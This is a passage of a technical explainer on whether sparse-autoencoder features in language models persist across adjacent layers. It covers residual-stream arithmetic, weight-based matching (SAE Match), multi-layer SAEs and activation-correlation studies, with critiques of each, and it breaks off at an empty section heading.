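# Features that persist across adjacent layers of a language model, and their use for interpretability and steering

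## Features, layers and what it means for a feature to persist

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, how likely every possible next token is. Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it takes little compute to study, has 12 layers, and Google's Gemma 2 2B has 26. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain such a model from the numbers inside it, not only from the text it produces. They usually explain it in terms of features. A feature is a property, such as "this passage is in French", that has a recognisable trace in those numbers.

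Researchers normally search for features one layer at a time, and they find many of the same features in neighbouring layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most features in the model's main channel, the residual stream, stayed relatively unchanged across layers. Some researchers follow a feature through the layers to explain where it came from, or steer the model using the whole chain of matching features. Others treat the copies as redundant and build tools to remove them. To judge either approach, one needs to know what a transformer carries from layer to layer and what would count as a copy.

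### The residual stream

The model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. It has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers pass information to each other.

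Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up which noun the pronoun refers to. The MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, a small network in its own right) works on one position at a time and computes new quantities from what it finds there. Both blocks read the stream and add their result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer $\ell$ as

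$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector that the token starts with. After layer 10, then, the stream is the starting vector plus twenty block outputs, and nothing in the equation shrinks the older terms. The formula leaves out one step, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge: the model normalises the vector, rescaling it to a standard size, before a block reads it. For many purposes that omission is harmless. For persistence it matters quite a bit.

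### Features and sparse autoencoders

Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the model's activations (its internal vectors) that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Most work on persistence uses a narrower definition, in which a feature is a single direction. For example, French text increases the vector's component along a "French" direction, so projecting onto that direction measures how French the text is. There is good evidence that some concepts work this way, but it is doubtful that all do, and Barez and colleagues call the idea a useful approximation that holds in some settings. In practice, researchers usually name a feature before anyone has tested whether it has a causal bearing on the concept.

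The directions are not simply the 768 coordinates. One could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the weights that read and write it, without changing the model's behaviour, so no coordinate has a special claim to meaning. Models also seem to store more features than they have dimensions, on directions that overlap slightly. The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give its two halves as

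$$a(x) = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $a(x)$ of feature activations. The function $\sigma$ keeps them non-negative and, together with a penalty during training, keeps most of them at zero. The decoder approximates $x$ by $\hat{x}$, a weighted sum of learned directions. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, written $d_i$ below, is the decoder direction of feature $i$, which the feature contributes to this sum when it is active.

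*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses ready-made SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer for GPT-2 and 16,000 per layer for Gemma. In the Gemma SAEs, roughly 100 features are active at once on average, though this varies somewhat by layer. Researchers can also train SAEs on the output of an attention or MLP block alone, but persistence mostly concerns the residual stream, because it can carry a vector from one layer to the next.

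Each layer has its own SAE, trained independently of the others, so feature 4,000 of layer 7 has nothing to do with feature 4,000 of layer 8. Researchers have to match features across layers, and which features count as persisting depends on the matching criterion.

### Ablation and steering

Two interventions recur throughout this literature. Ablation removes a feature's contribution to see what changes. For a set $S$ of features, *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* subtracts their decoder contributions from the stream at each token:

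$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} a_i(x)\, d_i.$$

This leaves unchanged the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Otherwise, we would measure the feature's effect together with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error.

Steering pushes the output towards or away from a concept while the model runs. The simplest method replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a chosen vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. To steer with an SAE feature, Arad and colleagues raise its activation by a multiple $s$ of the largest activation on the prompt, then decode. This adds a multiple of $d_i$, but the model then continues from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, so it loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The strength has to be chosen carefully, because too low a value has no effect and too high a value makes the model repeat itself.

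### Four tests of persistence

Take a feature $i$ in one layer and a feature $j$ in a later one. To say that the first persists as the second can mean any of these:

1. Same direction: the decoder directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ point the same way, so that their cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) is close to 1.
2. Same activity: the two features are active on the same tokens across a large body of text.
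3. Same meaning: a reader, human or machine, gives both the same description.
4. Same causal effect: ablating or steering either one changes the output in the same way.

It would be convenient if these went together, and often they do. But each can hold without the others.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary note from Anthropic, compares two ways to decide whether two features are the same. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues counts them as one if they share a direction, whereas the note's crosscoder (a sparse dictionary that covers several layers with one shared set of features) counts them as one if they are active on the same data. One feature in the note stays active throughout the model while its direction changes rapidly. Someone searching by direction would conclude that this feature had disappeared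 and that others had replaced it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP blocks cause such drift by passing many features on unaltered but along a different axis.

The same direction can also have different effects at different layers. For small $\alpha$, adding $\alpha v$ to the stream at layer $\ell$ changes the model's output scores by approximately $\alpha J_\ell v$, where the matrix $J_\ell$ measures how sensitive those scores are to each direction of the stream at that layer. $J_\ell$ depends on the later layers, so adding a vector with twenty layers remaining may have a quite different effect from adding it with three remaining. If $J_\ell v = 0$, a small push along $v$ has almost no effect on the output, even if the stream carries $v$ unchanged through the remaining layers.

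Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this formula to argue the converse, that vectors with different directions can have the same effect, because adding to $v$ anything that $J_\ell$ sends to zero leaves the output unchanged. The argument holds to the extent that the approximation does. Their experiments are weaker support. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared a vector from contrasting prompts with a principal component of the activations. The cosine was −0.54, but the measured effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the procedure could as easily have returned that vector reversed, which to first order would reverse its effect. The scores would also be nearly equal if neither vector had much effect.

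Meaning is the hardest of the four to determine, because a reader can judge it by two kinds of evidence: the texts that activate a feature, or the tokens its decoder direction would promote if projected directly onto the vocabulary. Arad and colleagues show that the two can disagree, and that even when they agree, steering with the feature may not produce the expected word. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model is active on the word "primary", and its projected tokens are spellings of "primary" too, so any reader would label it confidently. Yet steering with it hardly raises the probability of that word. At high strength, it makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has "hair" and its variants as its projected tokens, and steering with it at a suitable strength produces a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, but the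 tokens that activate it most strongly are not hair words.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features per layer in two sizes of Gemma 2 and found that features in the first half of the model mostly mark what is in the input, while those in the last third mostly promote tokens in the output. An early feature and a late one could therefore both be labeled "primary" even though the early one registers the current word and the late one predicts the next. Labels are even less reliable in the middle layers. *From Input to Output* (2026), which develops automated descriptions of SAE features, finds that neither input nor output evidence alone reliably describes what a feature in these layers does to the output. A figure for how many features persist is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

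### Why some persistence comes free

The sum in the residual-stream equation already implies a good deal of persistence, because each block can only add to the stream. Whatever an early block writes stays there until a later block writes its negative, so a component that no later block changes will have the same direction and length twenty layers later.

Its size relative to the rest of the stream does change. Suppose the stream at some point consists of a single component of length 3, and each of the next ten layers adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it. The squared length of the stream is then 9 + 10 = 19, so its length is $\sqrt{19}$, about 4.36. The original component still has length 3, so its share of the stream's length has fallen from 1 to $3/\sqrt{19}$, about 0.69. Because normalisation rescales the stream to a fixed length before each block, a later block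 that reads along this direction with the same weights receives 69% of the signal it would have received at the start. After forty such layers, the share would be 3/7, or about 0.43.

*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), an Alignment Forum post by StefanHex and TurnTrout, found that the length of the residual stream in the 48-layer GPT2-XL grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. At that rate, a component that no layer changes loses about four fifths of its share of the stream over those 36 layers. Later blocks don't appear to compensate by reading with larger weights, since an analysis cited in the post found that reading weights stay stable in size through the layers while writing weights grow. A particular block may still be very sensitive to a particular direction written by an earlier layer.

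How much we can infer from a feature's persistence depends on whether models routinely delete old information from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues expect space in the stream to be scarce, because halfway through a 50-layer model the MLP neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. They also report hints that some neurons and attention heads delete old information by reading it and writing its negative. If that were routine, any feature that remained would probably still have a use. StefanHex and TurnTrout suggest instead that models mostly leave old vectors in place and outweigh them by writing larger new ones. Each block receives only the normalised stream, which makes it hard to write a vector of the right size to cancel an old one. They offer this as a guess, and it doesn't fit some of the models they examined, in which the stream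 shrinks in places. But if it is even partly right, the stream of a deep model contains a lot of old information that is no longer needed, and a good SAE will find some of it in layer after layer.

### Signal or noise

A persistent feature can be interpreted in two ways. It may be signal, marking a variable that the model maintains because later layers use it. *Talking Heads* describes an example in two language models, where early layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, where they persist until later layers read them. The models use this mechanism in one task to suppress particular items in the context.

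Persistence may be noise when the same feature is counted again at each layer. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features are each present over five layers and combine into a third that is present for the last three. Separate SAEs list thirteen features instead of three, and most of the causal connections between them only link a feature to its own copy in another layer. Cross-layer transcoders are one attempt to collapse such chains. They are dictionaries whose features read one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Persistence can also be noise when a component stays in the residual stream but nothing downstream reads it.

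Matching directions, activity or labels can't separate these possibilities, because a leftover feature matches on all three. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from statistical presence in the activations to an account that predicts new behaviour. Causal use is near the top of the scale and requires that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. They also note that a network may not use a feature even if it is easy to describe in words.

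Ablation can test whether a persistent feature is still used in the later layer. The feature is removed from that layer only, on texts where it is active. If the output changes, something downstream was still using it. If the output doesn't change, the feature may be a leftover, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because other components sometimes compensate for the removal, and an SAE may have captured only part of the feature. Ablating the earlier feature instead tests whether the two features are one fact counted twice, in which case the later one should disappear too. If the later one survives, the model has another source for it.

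Without active maintenance, a component keeps the same length and direction while its share of the stream declines, as in the worked example. If a component instead grows in proportion to the stream, later blocks have added to it. Later blocks have also acted if its direction changes while its activity stays the same, either by moving it to a new axis or by writing something correlated beside it. Drift is therefore better evidence of ongoing computation than a perfect match would be, even though it looks like a failure to persist on the direction test.

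A feature can also be signal in some layers and noise in later ones. For example, the last block that uses it may be at layer 12, while the residual stream carries it on to layer 26.

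## Matching features between layers by their weights

To test whether later layers still use a feature, researchers first have to find it in the next layer's dictionary, where it has a different number. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2025) treats this as a reordering problem. If two layers contain mostly the same features, the second dictionary is roughly a shuffled copy of the first, and the task is to undo the shuffle. The paper's method, SAE Match, uses only the weights of the two SAEs, which saves the compute needed to run large amounts of text through the model to see which features are active together.

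In slides on the work, Balagansky and colleagues say they assume that most features in the residual stream stay the same from layer to layer, and that the same feature has the same vector in every layer's dictionary. SAE Match therefore starts from the same-direction test of persistence. If a feature's direction changes quickly across layers while the feature stays active on the same text, as happened with one feature in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder, SAE Match will probably match it to the wrong feature.

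### Assigning partners

Write $d_i^A$ for the decoder direction of feature $i$ in the earlier layer and $d_j^B$ for that of feature $j$ in the later one. A permutation $\pi$ gives every feature of layer A exactly one partner in layer B and never uses a partner twice. In its simplest form, SAE Match looks for the permutation that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert d_i^A - d_{\pi(i)}^B \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert d_i^A \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert d_{\pi(i)}^B \rVert^2 - 2\sum_i d_i^A \cdot d_{\pi(i)}^B.$$

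Permuting the features doesn't change either sum of squared lengths, so minimising the distance means maximising the sum of the inner products between matched features. This is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs given how well each worker would do each job. With 16,000 features there are far too many permutations to search, but standard solvers find the best one exactly, in time that grows at worst with about the cube of the number of features.

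As an example, suppose layer A has features for French, code and brackets, layer B has features B1, B2 and B3, and all six decoder directions have length 1. Their inner products are:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Code | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Brackets | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

French is matched to B2. Code and brackets both resemble B1, but a permutation can match only one of them to it. Matching code to B1 gives a total similarity of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8, and matching brackets to B1 gives 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.7. The best permutation therefore matches code to B1 and brackets to B3, although the brackets direction is almost perpendicular to B3. Code and brackets may have merged into B1, and B3 may be newly computed, but a permutation can't represent either change.

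### Folding in the thresholds

The SAEs in these experiments use an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta_i$. If the encoder's value for the feature is above $\theta_i$, the value passes through unchanged, and otherwise it becomes zero. The decoder directions all have similar lengths, so comparing them directly ignores how strongly each feature is active. Balagansky and colleagues noticed that the average threshold rises through the layers along with the length of the residual stream, and they use the thresholds as a measure of scale. They fold each threshold into the weights:

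$$d'_i = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad w'_i = \frac{w_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b'_i = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad \theta'_i = 1,$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the encoder weights and encoder bias of feature $i$. Every activation becomes $\theta_i$ times smaller and its decoder direction $\theta_i$ times longer, so the SAE's output stays the same. The folded direction is the vector that the feature contributes when it is only just active.

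Folding can change the match. If brackets has a threshold of 2 and the other five features have thresholds of 1, the bottom row of the table doubles. Matching B1 to code then gives a total of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.9, while matching it to brackets gives 0.9 + 0.1 + 1.4 = 2.4, so code is matched to B3. But if the thresholds in layer B were all 3 because the stream had grown, both totals would triple and the choice would be the same. When matching uses decoder weights alone, folding can change the result only through differences between features of the same layer. Balagansky and colleagues motivate folding by the growth of the stream, but uniform growth doesn't change which permutation has the highest total.

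Scale does matter when one uses the match to carry activations from one layer to the next, because a feature with an activation of 5 in one dictionary might need 15 in the other. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, the follow-up paper by an overlapping team, tested folding on layers 14 and 15. Folding helped to carry activations across but made almost no difference to finding the permutation, except when the comparison included the encoder bias.

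Part of the original evidence for folding is circular. Balagansky and colleagues found that the folded match had a lower error than the unfolded match, but they measured both on folded weights. The folded match is by definition the one with the smallest total error on those weights, so it would have had the lower error regardless of what the features meant. Two other results are more informative. When features were matched with folding, a language model judged more of the pairs to have similar meanings, and the paired features were active together more often.

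### How well the partners agree

Balagansky and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google trained on the model. They took one residual-stream SAE with about 16,000 features for each of the 26 layers (numbered 0 to 25) and matched features between layers using encoder and decoder weights together. They repeated some of the tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

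The matching error by itself is hard to interpret because, as Balagansky and colleagues point out, the weights have different scales at different depths. In the plots of folded decoder error, the axis runs to 0.01 for layers 11 and 12, 0.04 for layers 19 and 20, and 0.1 for layers 23 and 24, but the matches between layers 23 and 24 aren't necessarily ten times worse than those between layers 11 and 12.

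The same difficulty arises within a layer. Two folded directions with lengths $r$ and $s$ and cosine similarity $c$ have a squared distance of $r^2 + s^2 - 2rsc$. Two perpendicular directions of length 0.1 therefore have a squared distance of 0.02. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are clearly a better match, but their squared distance is 0.1, five times as large. A low error can mean that the two directions are similar, or only that both features have low thresholds.

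Even so, the error tracks meaning to some extent. Among the example pairs from layers 19 and 20, a feature for sports players and their statistics is matched with one that has nearly the same description, while a feature for organisations and research institutions is matched with one for installation processes. For a wider check, Balagansky and colleagues took feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, and had GPT-4o mini grade each pair as "same", "maybe" or "different". Each experiment used about 1,600 grades, covering 100 chains of matched features over 16 layers. GPT-4o mini tended to grade pairs with lower error as more similar.

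The standard for grading two features as the same was fairly low. An example in the grading instructions gives the top grade to a pair in which one feature is for words about data labelling and classification and the other is for labels or identifiers in a structured format. These might be the same feature, but they might equally be two features on one subject. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, and vague descriptions are easy to match. The grades are therefore better evidence that matched features share a topic than that they are the same feature.

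Almost no pairs in the early layers got the grade "same", and the number began to rise only after layer 10. The probability that partners were active together followed a similar curve but stayed above zero in the early layers. In a preprint, Balagansky and colleagues suggested that early features respond to several unrelated things and that the Neuronpedia description captures only one of them. In the conference version, their main explanation is that the early SAEs differ in sparsity. The average number of active features is 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When they chose SAEs with more even sparsity, the matched features gave a better approximation of the next layer's vectors.

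Uneven sparsity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The SAEs for layers 5 to 10 all have between 68 and 77 active features on average, but feature pairs from those layers still rarely counted as the same. Early layers may change their features more, in which case the poor matches would reflect a property of the model.

To see how long features last, Balagansky and colleagues matched layers 10, 12 and 20 directly with every later layer. The average grade declined gradually, and they judged that the similarity remained significant for about five layers. They also chained the one-layer matches, using layer 11's partner to find layer 12's and so on. The chained matches worked for nearby layers but diverged from the direct matches farther on. Some divergence is expected, because after one wrong match the chain continues from the wrong feature. If 90% of the matches at each step were right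 and errors never cancelled, 59% of chains would be right after five steps.

They also compared which weights to match on, using the probability that matched features in layers 19 and 20 are active together. Decoder weights alone did about as well as encoder and decoder weights combined, and encoder weights alone did poorly. Folding may partly explain this, because it multiplies the decoder weights by the threshold and divides the encoder weights by it. Where thresholds are large, the decoder term therefore dominates the combined distance. Agreement between encoder and decoder matching would have been weak evidence that the matched features were closely aligned. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the two assignments can largely agree even when far fewer of the paired features are closely aligned.

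### Skipping a layer

The most ambitious test uses matched features to replace a layer's computation. The SAE at layer $t$ encodes the residual stream, the permutation $P$ renumbers the active features, and the next layer's decoder turns them into an approximation of the next layer's vector:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t+1)}\, P\, a_t(x_t) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(t+1)}.$$

The model then continues from $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ without computing the layer in between. Balagansky and colleagues measured how much the model's prediction loss increased and how much of the variance in the true vector the approximation explained. They used 100 samples each from web text, Wikipedia and code, with up to 1,024 tokens per sample. They describe the increase in loss from layer 10 onwards as minimal. It was smallest on web text, and on code the results got worse at the last layer.

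From this they conclude that matched features share similar semantics. But the residual connection alone would also produce a small loss, because $x_t$ is already close to the true next vector if the skipped layer adds little. For example, if the stream grows by 4.5% in a layer, as in the GPT2-XL figure from the previous section, and the layer's addition is perpendicular to the old vector, the old and new vectors have a cosine similarity of 1/1.045, or about 0.96.

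Balagansky and colleagues ran a comparison that can separate these explanations. As a baseline, they used the SAE's reconstruction of layer $t$, with every feature in its old direction, as the vector for layer $t+1$. In the early layers, replacing the features with their matches from layer $t+1$ gave worse results than leaving them unchanged. In later layers, the folded match did as well as the baseline. In a separate test on layers 20 and 21, replacing the features again gave a higher loss. If the later dictionary captured how each feature changes from one layer to the next, using the new directions should have improved the approximation, but in these results it did not.

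A further experiment by Balagansky and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced a feature's direction with its matched partner's only when the matching error was below a cutoff, and otherwise kept the old direction. Lower cutoffs generally led the approximation to explain more variance. They reasonably take this as evidence that matching error reflects similarity of meaning. The result also implies that for many features, the old direction approximated the next layer better than the assigned partner did.

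The sparsity of the SAEs also affects the test. For layers 20 and 21, Balagansky and colleagues compared five SAEs with different average numbers of active features. The loss fell as more features were active, with or without matching, because denser SAEs reconstruct the stream better. But the variance explained by the matched features peaked at about 70 active features. Above about 100, they found it harder to match all the features accurately, and the mismatches made the approximation worse. Reconstructions without matching had no such peak, which suggests that the matching itself causes the decline. The exact position of the peak may not mean much, since the comparison covers only five SAEs at one pair of layers.

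Even a perfect swap would have shown only that the skipped layer changes little on ordinary text and that the model doesn't need that change. It wouldn't have shown that later layers use the features that persist, because the loss would be just as low if half of those features were no longer used.

### Features without a partner

SAE Match always returns a full set of pairs, so the number of pairs doesn't measure how many features persist. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one match and suggest that these may need other methods. An error cutoff could remove the worst pairs, but it would have to differ between layers and, because of the thresholds' effect, probably between features too. Cosine similarity avoids that problem because it doesn't depend on vector length.

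The one-to-one constraint seems more harmful when matching features between layers, where the model can create, merge and split features, than when matching SAEs trained on the same layer. For two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that one-to-one matching produces nearly the same set of matched features as a looser rule that lets several features share a partner. But in the test on layers 14 and 15, giving each feature the partner with the highest cosine similarity, even if another feature already had it, explained more variance than the permutation did. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) finds that when SAEs are trained separately on Gemma 2 2B, a typical feature's connections to the next layer's dictionary are spread over the equivalent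 of about 43 features. Many of those connections may be incidental overlaps, but 43 is far more than the single partner that a permutation assumes.

Even well-matched features may not do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that 208 of 512 strong matches failed an ablation test. The matches were between SAEs trained with different seeds on one layer of a vision model, so the failure rate may be different between layers of a language model. Balagansky and colleagues' experiments can't be used to estimate that rate, because the layer-skipping test replaces the whole vector and doesn't isolate the effect of a single matched feature.

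## Measuring persistence by when features are active

SAE Match can pair two features that are never active on the same text. The same-activity test avoids this. Two studies applied the test in different ways. One used a single dictionary trained on all layers at once, and the other compared the separate dictionaries of neighbouring layers. Their results seem to conflict on how many layers features persist across.

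### One dictionary for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary SAE, with one encoder and one decoder, on the residual-stream vectors from every layer. Each vector is a separate training example, so 1,000 tokens in a 12-layer model give 12,000 examples. Feature 4,000 is the same feature at every layer, so features don't need to be matched across layers.

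Lawson and colleagues trained their main SAEs on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as the model has dimensions. For each vector, the encoder keeps the 32 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Replacing a layer's vector with its reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in the Pythia models but by 1.48 in Gemma, so the Gemma results deserve less weight.

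To measure how widely a feature is spread over the layers, they turn its activations on a token into a probability distribution. If $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of feature $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$, then

$$P(L=\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}.$$

The variance of the layer number $L$ under this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer, and it grows as the activity spreads out. They calculate this variance for single tokens and again after pooling all the tokens on which the feature is active. Two ratios summarise the results:

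$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\mathrm{Var}(L)}, \qquad R_{\text{token}} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{E[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid J)]}.$$

The first compares a typical feature's pooled variance with the variance over all features together. The second is the part of a feature's pooled variance found within single tokens.

Only the second ratio measures persistence. Suppose one feature is active only at layer 2 on half of its tokens and only at layer 8 on the other half. Its variance is 9 when pooled across tokens but 0 on any single token. Another feature is equally active at all of layers 2 to 8 on every token, so both variances are 4. The first feature has the higher pooled variance even though it is never active at more than one layer on the same token.

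Over 10 million tokens, $R_{\text{pooled}}$ was between 54% and 88% across the models and broadly rose with model size, while $R_{\text{token}}$ was only about 1 to 10%. A typical feature is therefore active at many layers over a large body of text, but at far fewer on any given token, possibly because some features activate at different depths in different contexts. A "panic" feature might activate in an early layer when the word itself appears, but only several layers later when panic has to be inferred from a description.

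### How strong the single-layer finding is

Lawson and colleagues softened this claim between versions of their paper. In a 2024 version (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2024), they wrote that on a single prompt a feature is "far more likely" to be active at a single layer. They had trained multi-layer SAEs only on the two smallest Pythia models, and their evidence for the claim was heatmaps of individual prompts, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they wrote that features are "often" active at a single layer for a given token or prompt. They also added the variance ratios and more models, but in the conclusion they still described most activations on a single prompt as isolated to one layer.

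The new abstract also reports a pooled variance about two orders of magnitude above the single-token variance. The body of the paper gives a ratio of 1 to 10%, which is one to two orders of magnitude.

Even a ratio of 5% is compatible with some persistence, because variance grows with the square of distance. A feature that is equally active at $n$ adjacent layers has a variance of $(n^2-1)/12$. In a 24-layer model with activity spread evenly over the layers, the total variance is about 48. If a feature's pooled variance is 70% of that, and 5% of the pooled variance occurs within single tokens, the single-token variance is about 1.7. A feature that stays active for four or five adjacent layers would produce roughly this value, but so would a mixture of many features active at one layer and a few active over a wide range. The ratio can't distinguish the two. The heatmaps are more consistent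 with the mixture, but they cover only example prompts.

The trend with model size is also less clear than it looks. Lawson and colleagues expected features to spread over more layers in larger models, because the vectors of adjacent layers are more similar there. $R_{\text{pooled}}$ does rise with size, but as the example shows, it can rise without any feature lasting longer on a token. They also counted the layers at which a feature is active on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens. This count showed no clear increase with size, perhaps partly because of the threshold. In the SAE for the smallest Pythia, 32 of the 32,768 features are active per token at each layer, so the average feature is active on about 9,800 tokens per layer, just below the threshold. Larger models have larger dictionaries in this experiment, so the average falls further.

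### Correlating features of neighbouring layers

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, kept the usual arrangement of one SAE per layer. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, using ready-made SAEs with 24,576 features each, and compared every feature with every feature of the next layer. That gives more than six billion pairs. They used four measures:

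| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Whether the two activations rise and fall together |
| Jaccard similarity | Tokens on which both are active, as a share of tokens on which at least one is |
| Sufficiency | How often the later feature is active when the earlier one is |
| Necessity | How often the earlier feature is active when the later one is |

For the last three measures, a feature counts as active if it reaches at least 20% of its maximum. Suppose an earlier feature is active on 1,000 tokens and a later one on 100 of those tokens and no others. Necessity is then 1, but sufficiency and Jaccard similarity are both 0.1. The gap between necessity and sufficiency suggests that the later feature covers a special case of the earlier one.

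Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passed through if its Pearson correlation with some feature of the next layer is at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the figure rose to 80% in the later layers. One feature for "panic" persisted from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 at each step. Its GPT-3.5 labels varied from "panic and anxiety" to "a sense of urgency or crisis", so matching features by label might have missed it.

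The share depends on the 0.95 threshold. Balcells and colleagues chose it by looking at pairs of features near a candidate threshold, judging from the GPT-3.5 labels whether the two features meant the same thing, and adjusting the threshold until it stopped changing. They acknowledge that those labels are often wrong. Some of the turnover may come from training the SAEs separately, since even SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds don't learn all the same features. Running the same comparison on two such SAEs would show how much of the turnover comes from separate training.

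A feature without a counterpart in the next layer's SAE might still be in the residual stream if that SAE failed to represent it. To check, Balcells and colleagues took the part of the next layer's vector that its SAE did not reconstruct and measured how much of it lay along the missing feature's decoder direction from the earlier layer. They found no sign of the missing features and suggest that these no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged, though I would be more cautious about that conclusion.

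The check would miss a feature that had moved to a new direction or that the next SAE reconstructed as a sum of several other features.

### Combinations and specialised features

Some of the features that appear at a layer look like combinations of earlier ones. Balcells and colleagues searched for features that had exactly two neighbours in the previous layer with a necessity or sufficiency of at least 0.999. High necessity for both neighbours suggests an AND. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia is almost never active unless two layer 1 features are both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. High sufficiency suggests an OR, as with a layer 1 feature for the word "Life". It is active whenever either of two layer 0 features is, one for organisations with "Life" in their names and one for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

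Necessity and sufficiency each test only half of what defines a logic gate. An AND gate also requires the later feature to be active whenever both earlier ones are, which necessity doesn't measure. Likewise, high sufficiency doesn't rule out other causes for the later feature. Balcells and colleagues call the combinations quasi-Boolean and give examples, all from the first five layers, but don't report how many there are.

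In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) provide preliminary causal evidence about how features combine across layers. In Pythia-160m, they looked for pairs of features, one from the residual stream at layer 7 and one from layer 8's MLP output, that jointly predict a residual-stream feature after layer 8. They then ablated the MLP feature on tokens where both inputs were active. In 38,125 of 262,735 candidate combinations, this changed the resulting feature by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88% of those, neither input had a decoder cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the resulting feature, so matching by direction would have missed them. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 54%. Many of the resulting features are presumably new and so wouldn't be expected to point the same way as their inputs,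 which means the 88% is not an estimate of how often persistent features change direction.

Balcells and colleagues also found features that become more specialised. They linked similar features into a graph and used a clustering algorithm to find groups spanning several layers. In one group, a layer 2 feature is active on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a layer 4 feature is active only on evidence in court. In another, a general feature for "special" in layer 5 is followed by one in layer 7 for "Special" in the titles of law enforcement officials. They don't report how common this is or explain how it happens. The model may be computing the narrower feature, or the later SAE may just be dividing up the same information more finely.

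All four measures are correlational, so Balcells and colleagues ablated a sample of earlier features and recorded the change in the later ones. Pairs with higher similarity showed larger effects on average, but the relation was weak. Balcells and colleagues note that ablation can underestimate an earlier feature's causal effect when another earlier feature can also activate the later one.

### Why the two studies can disagree

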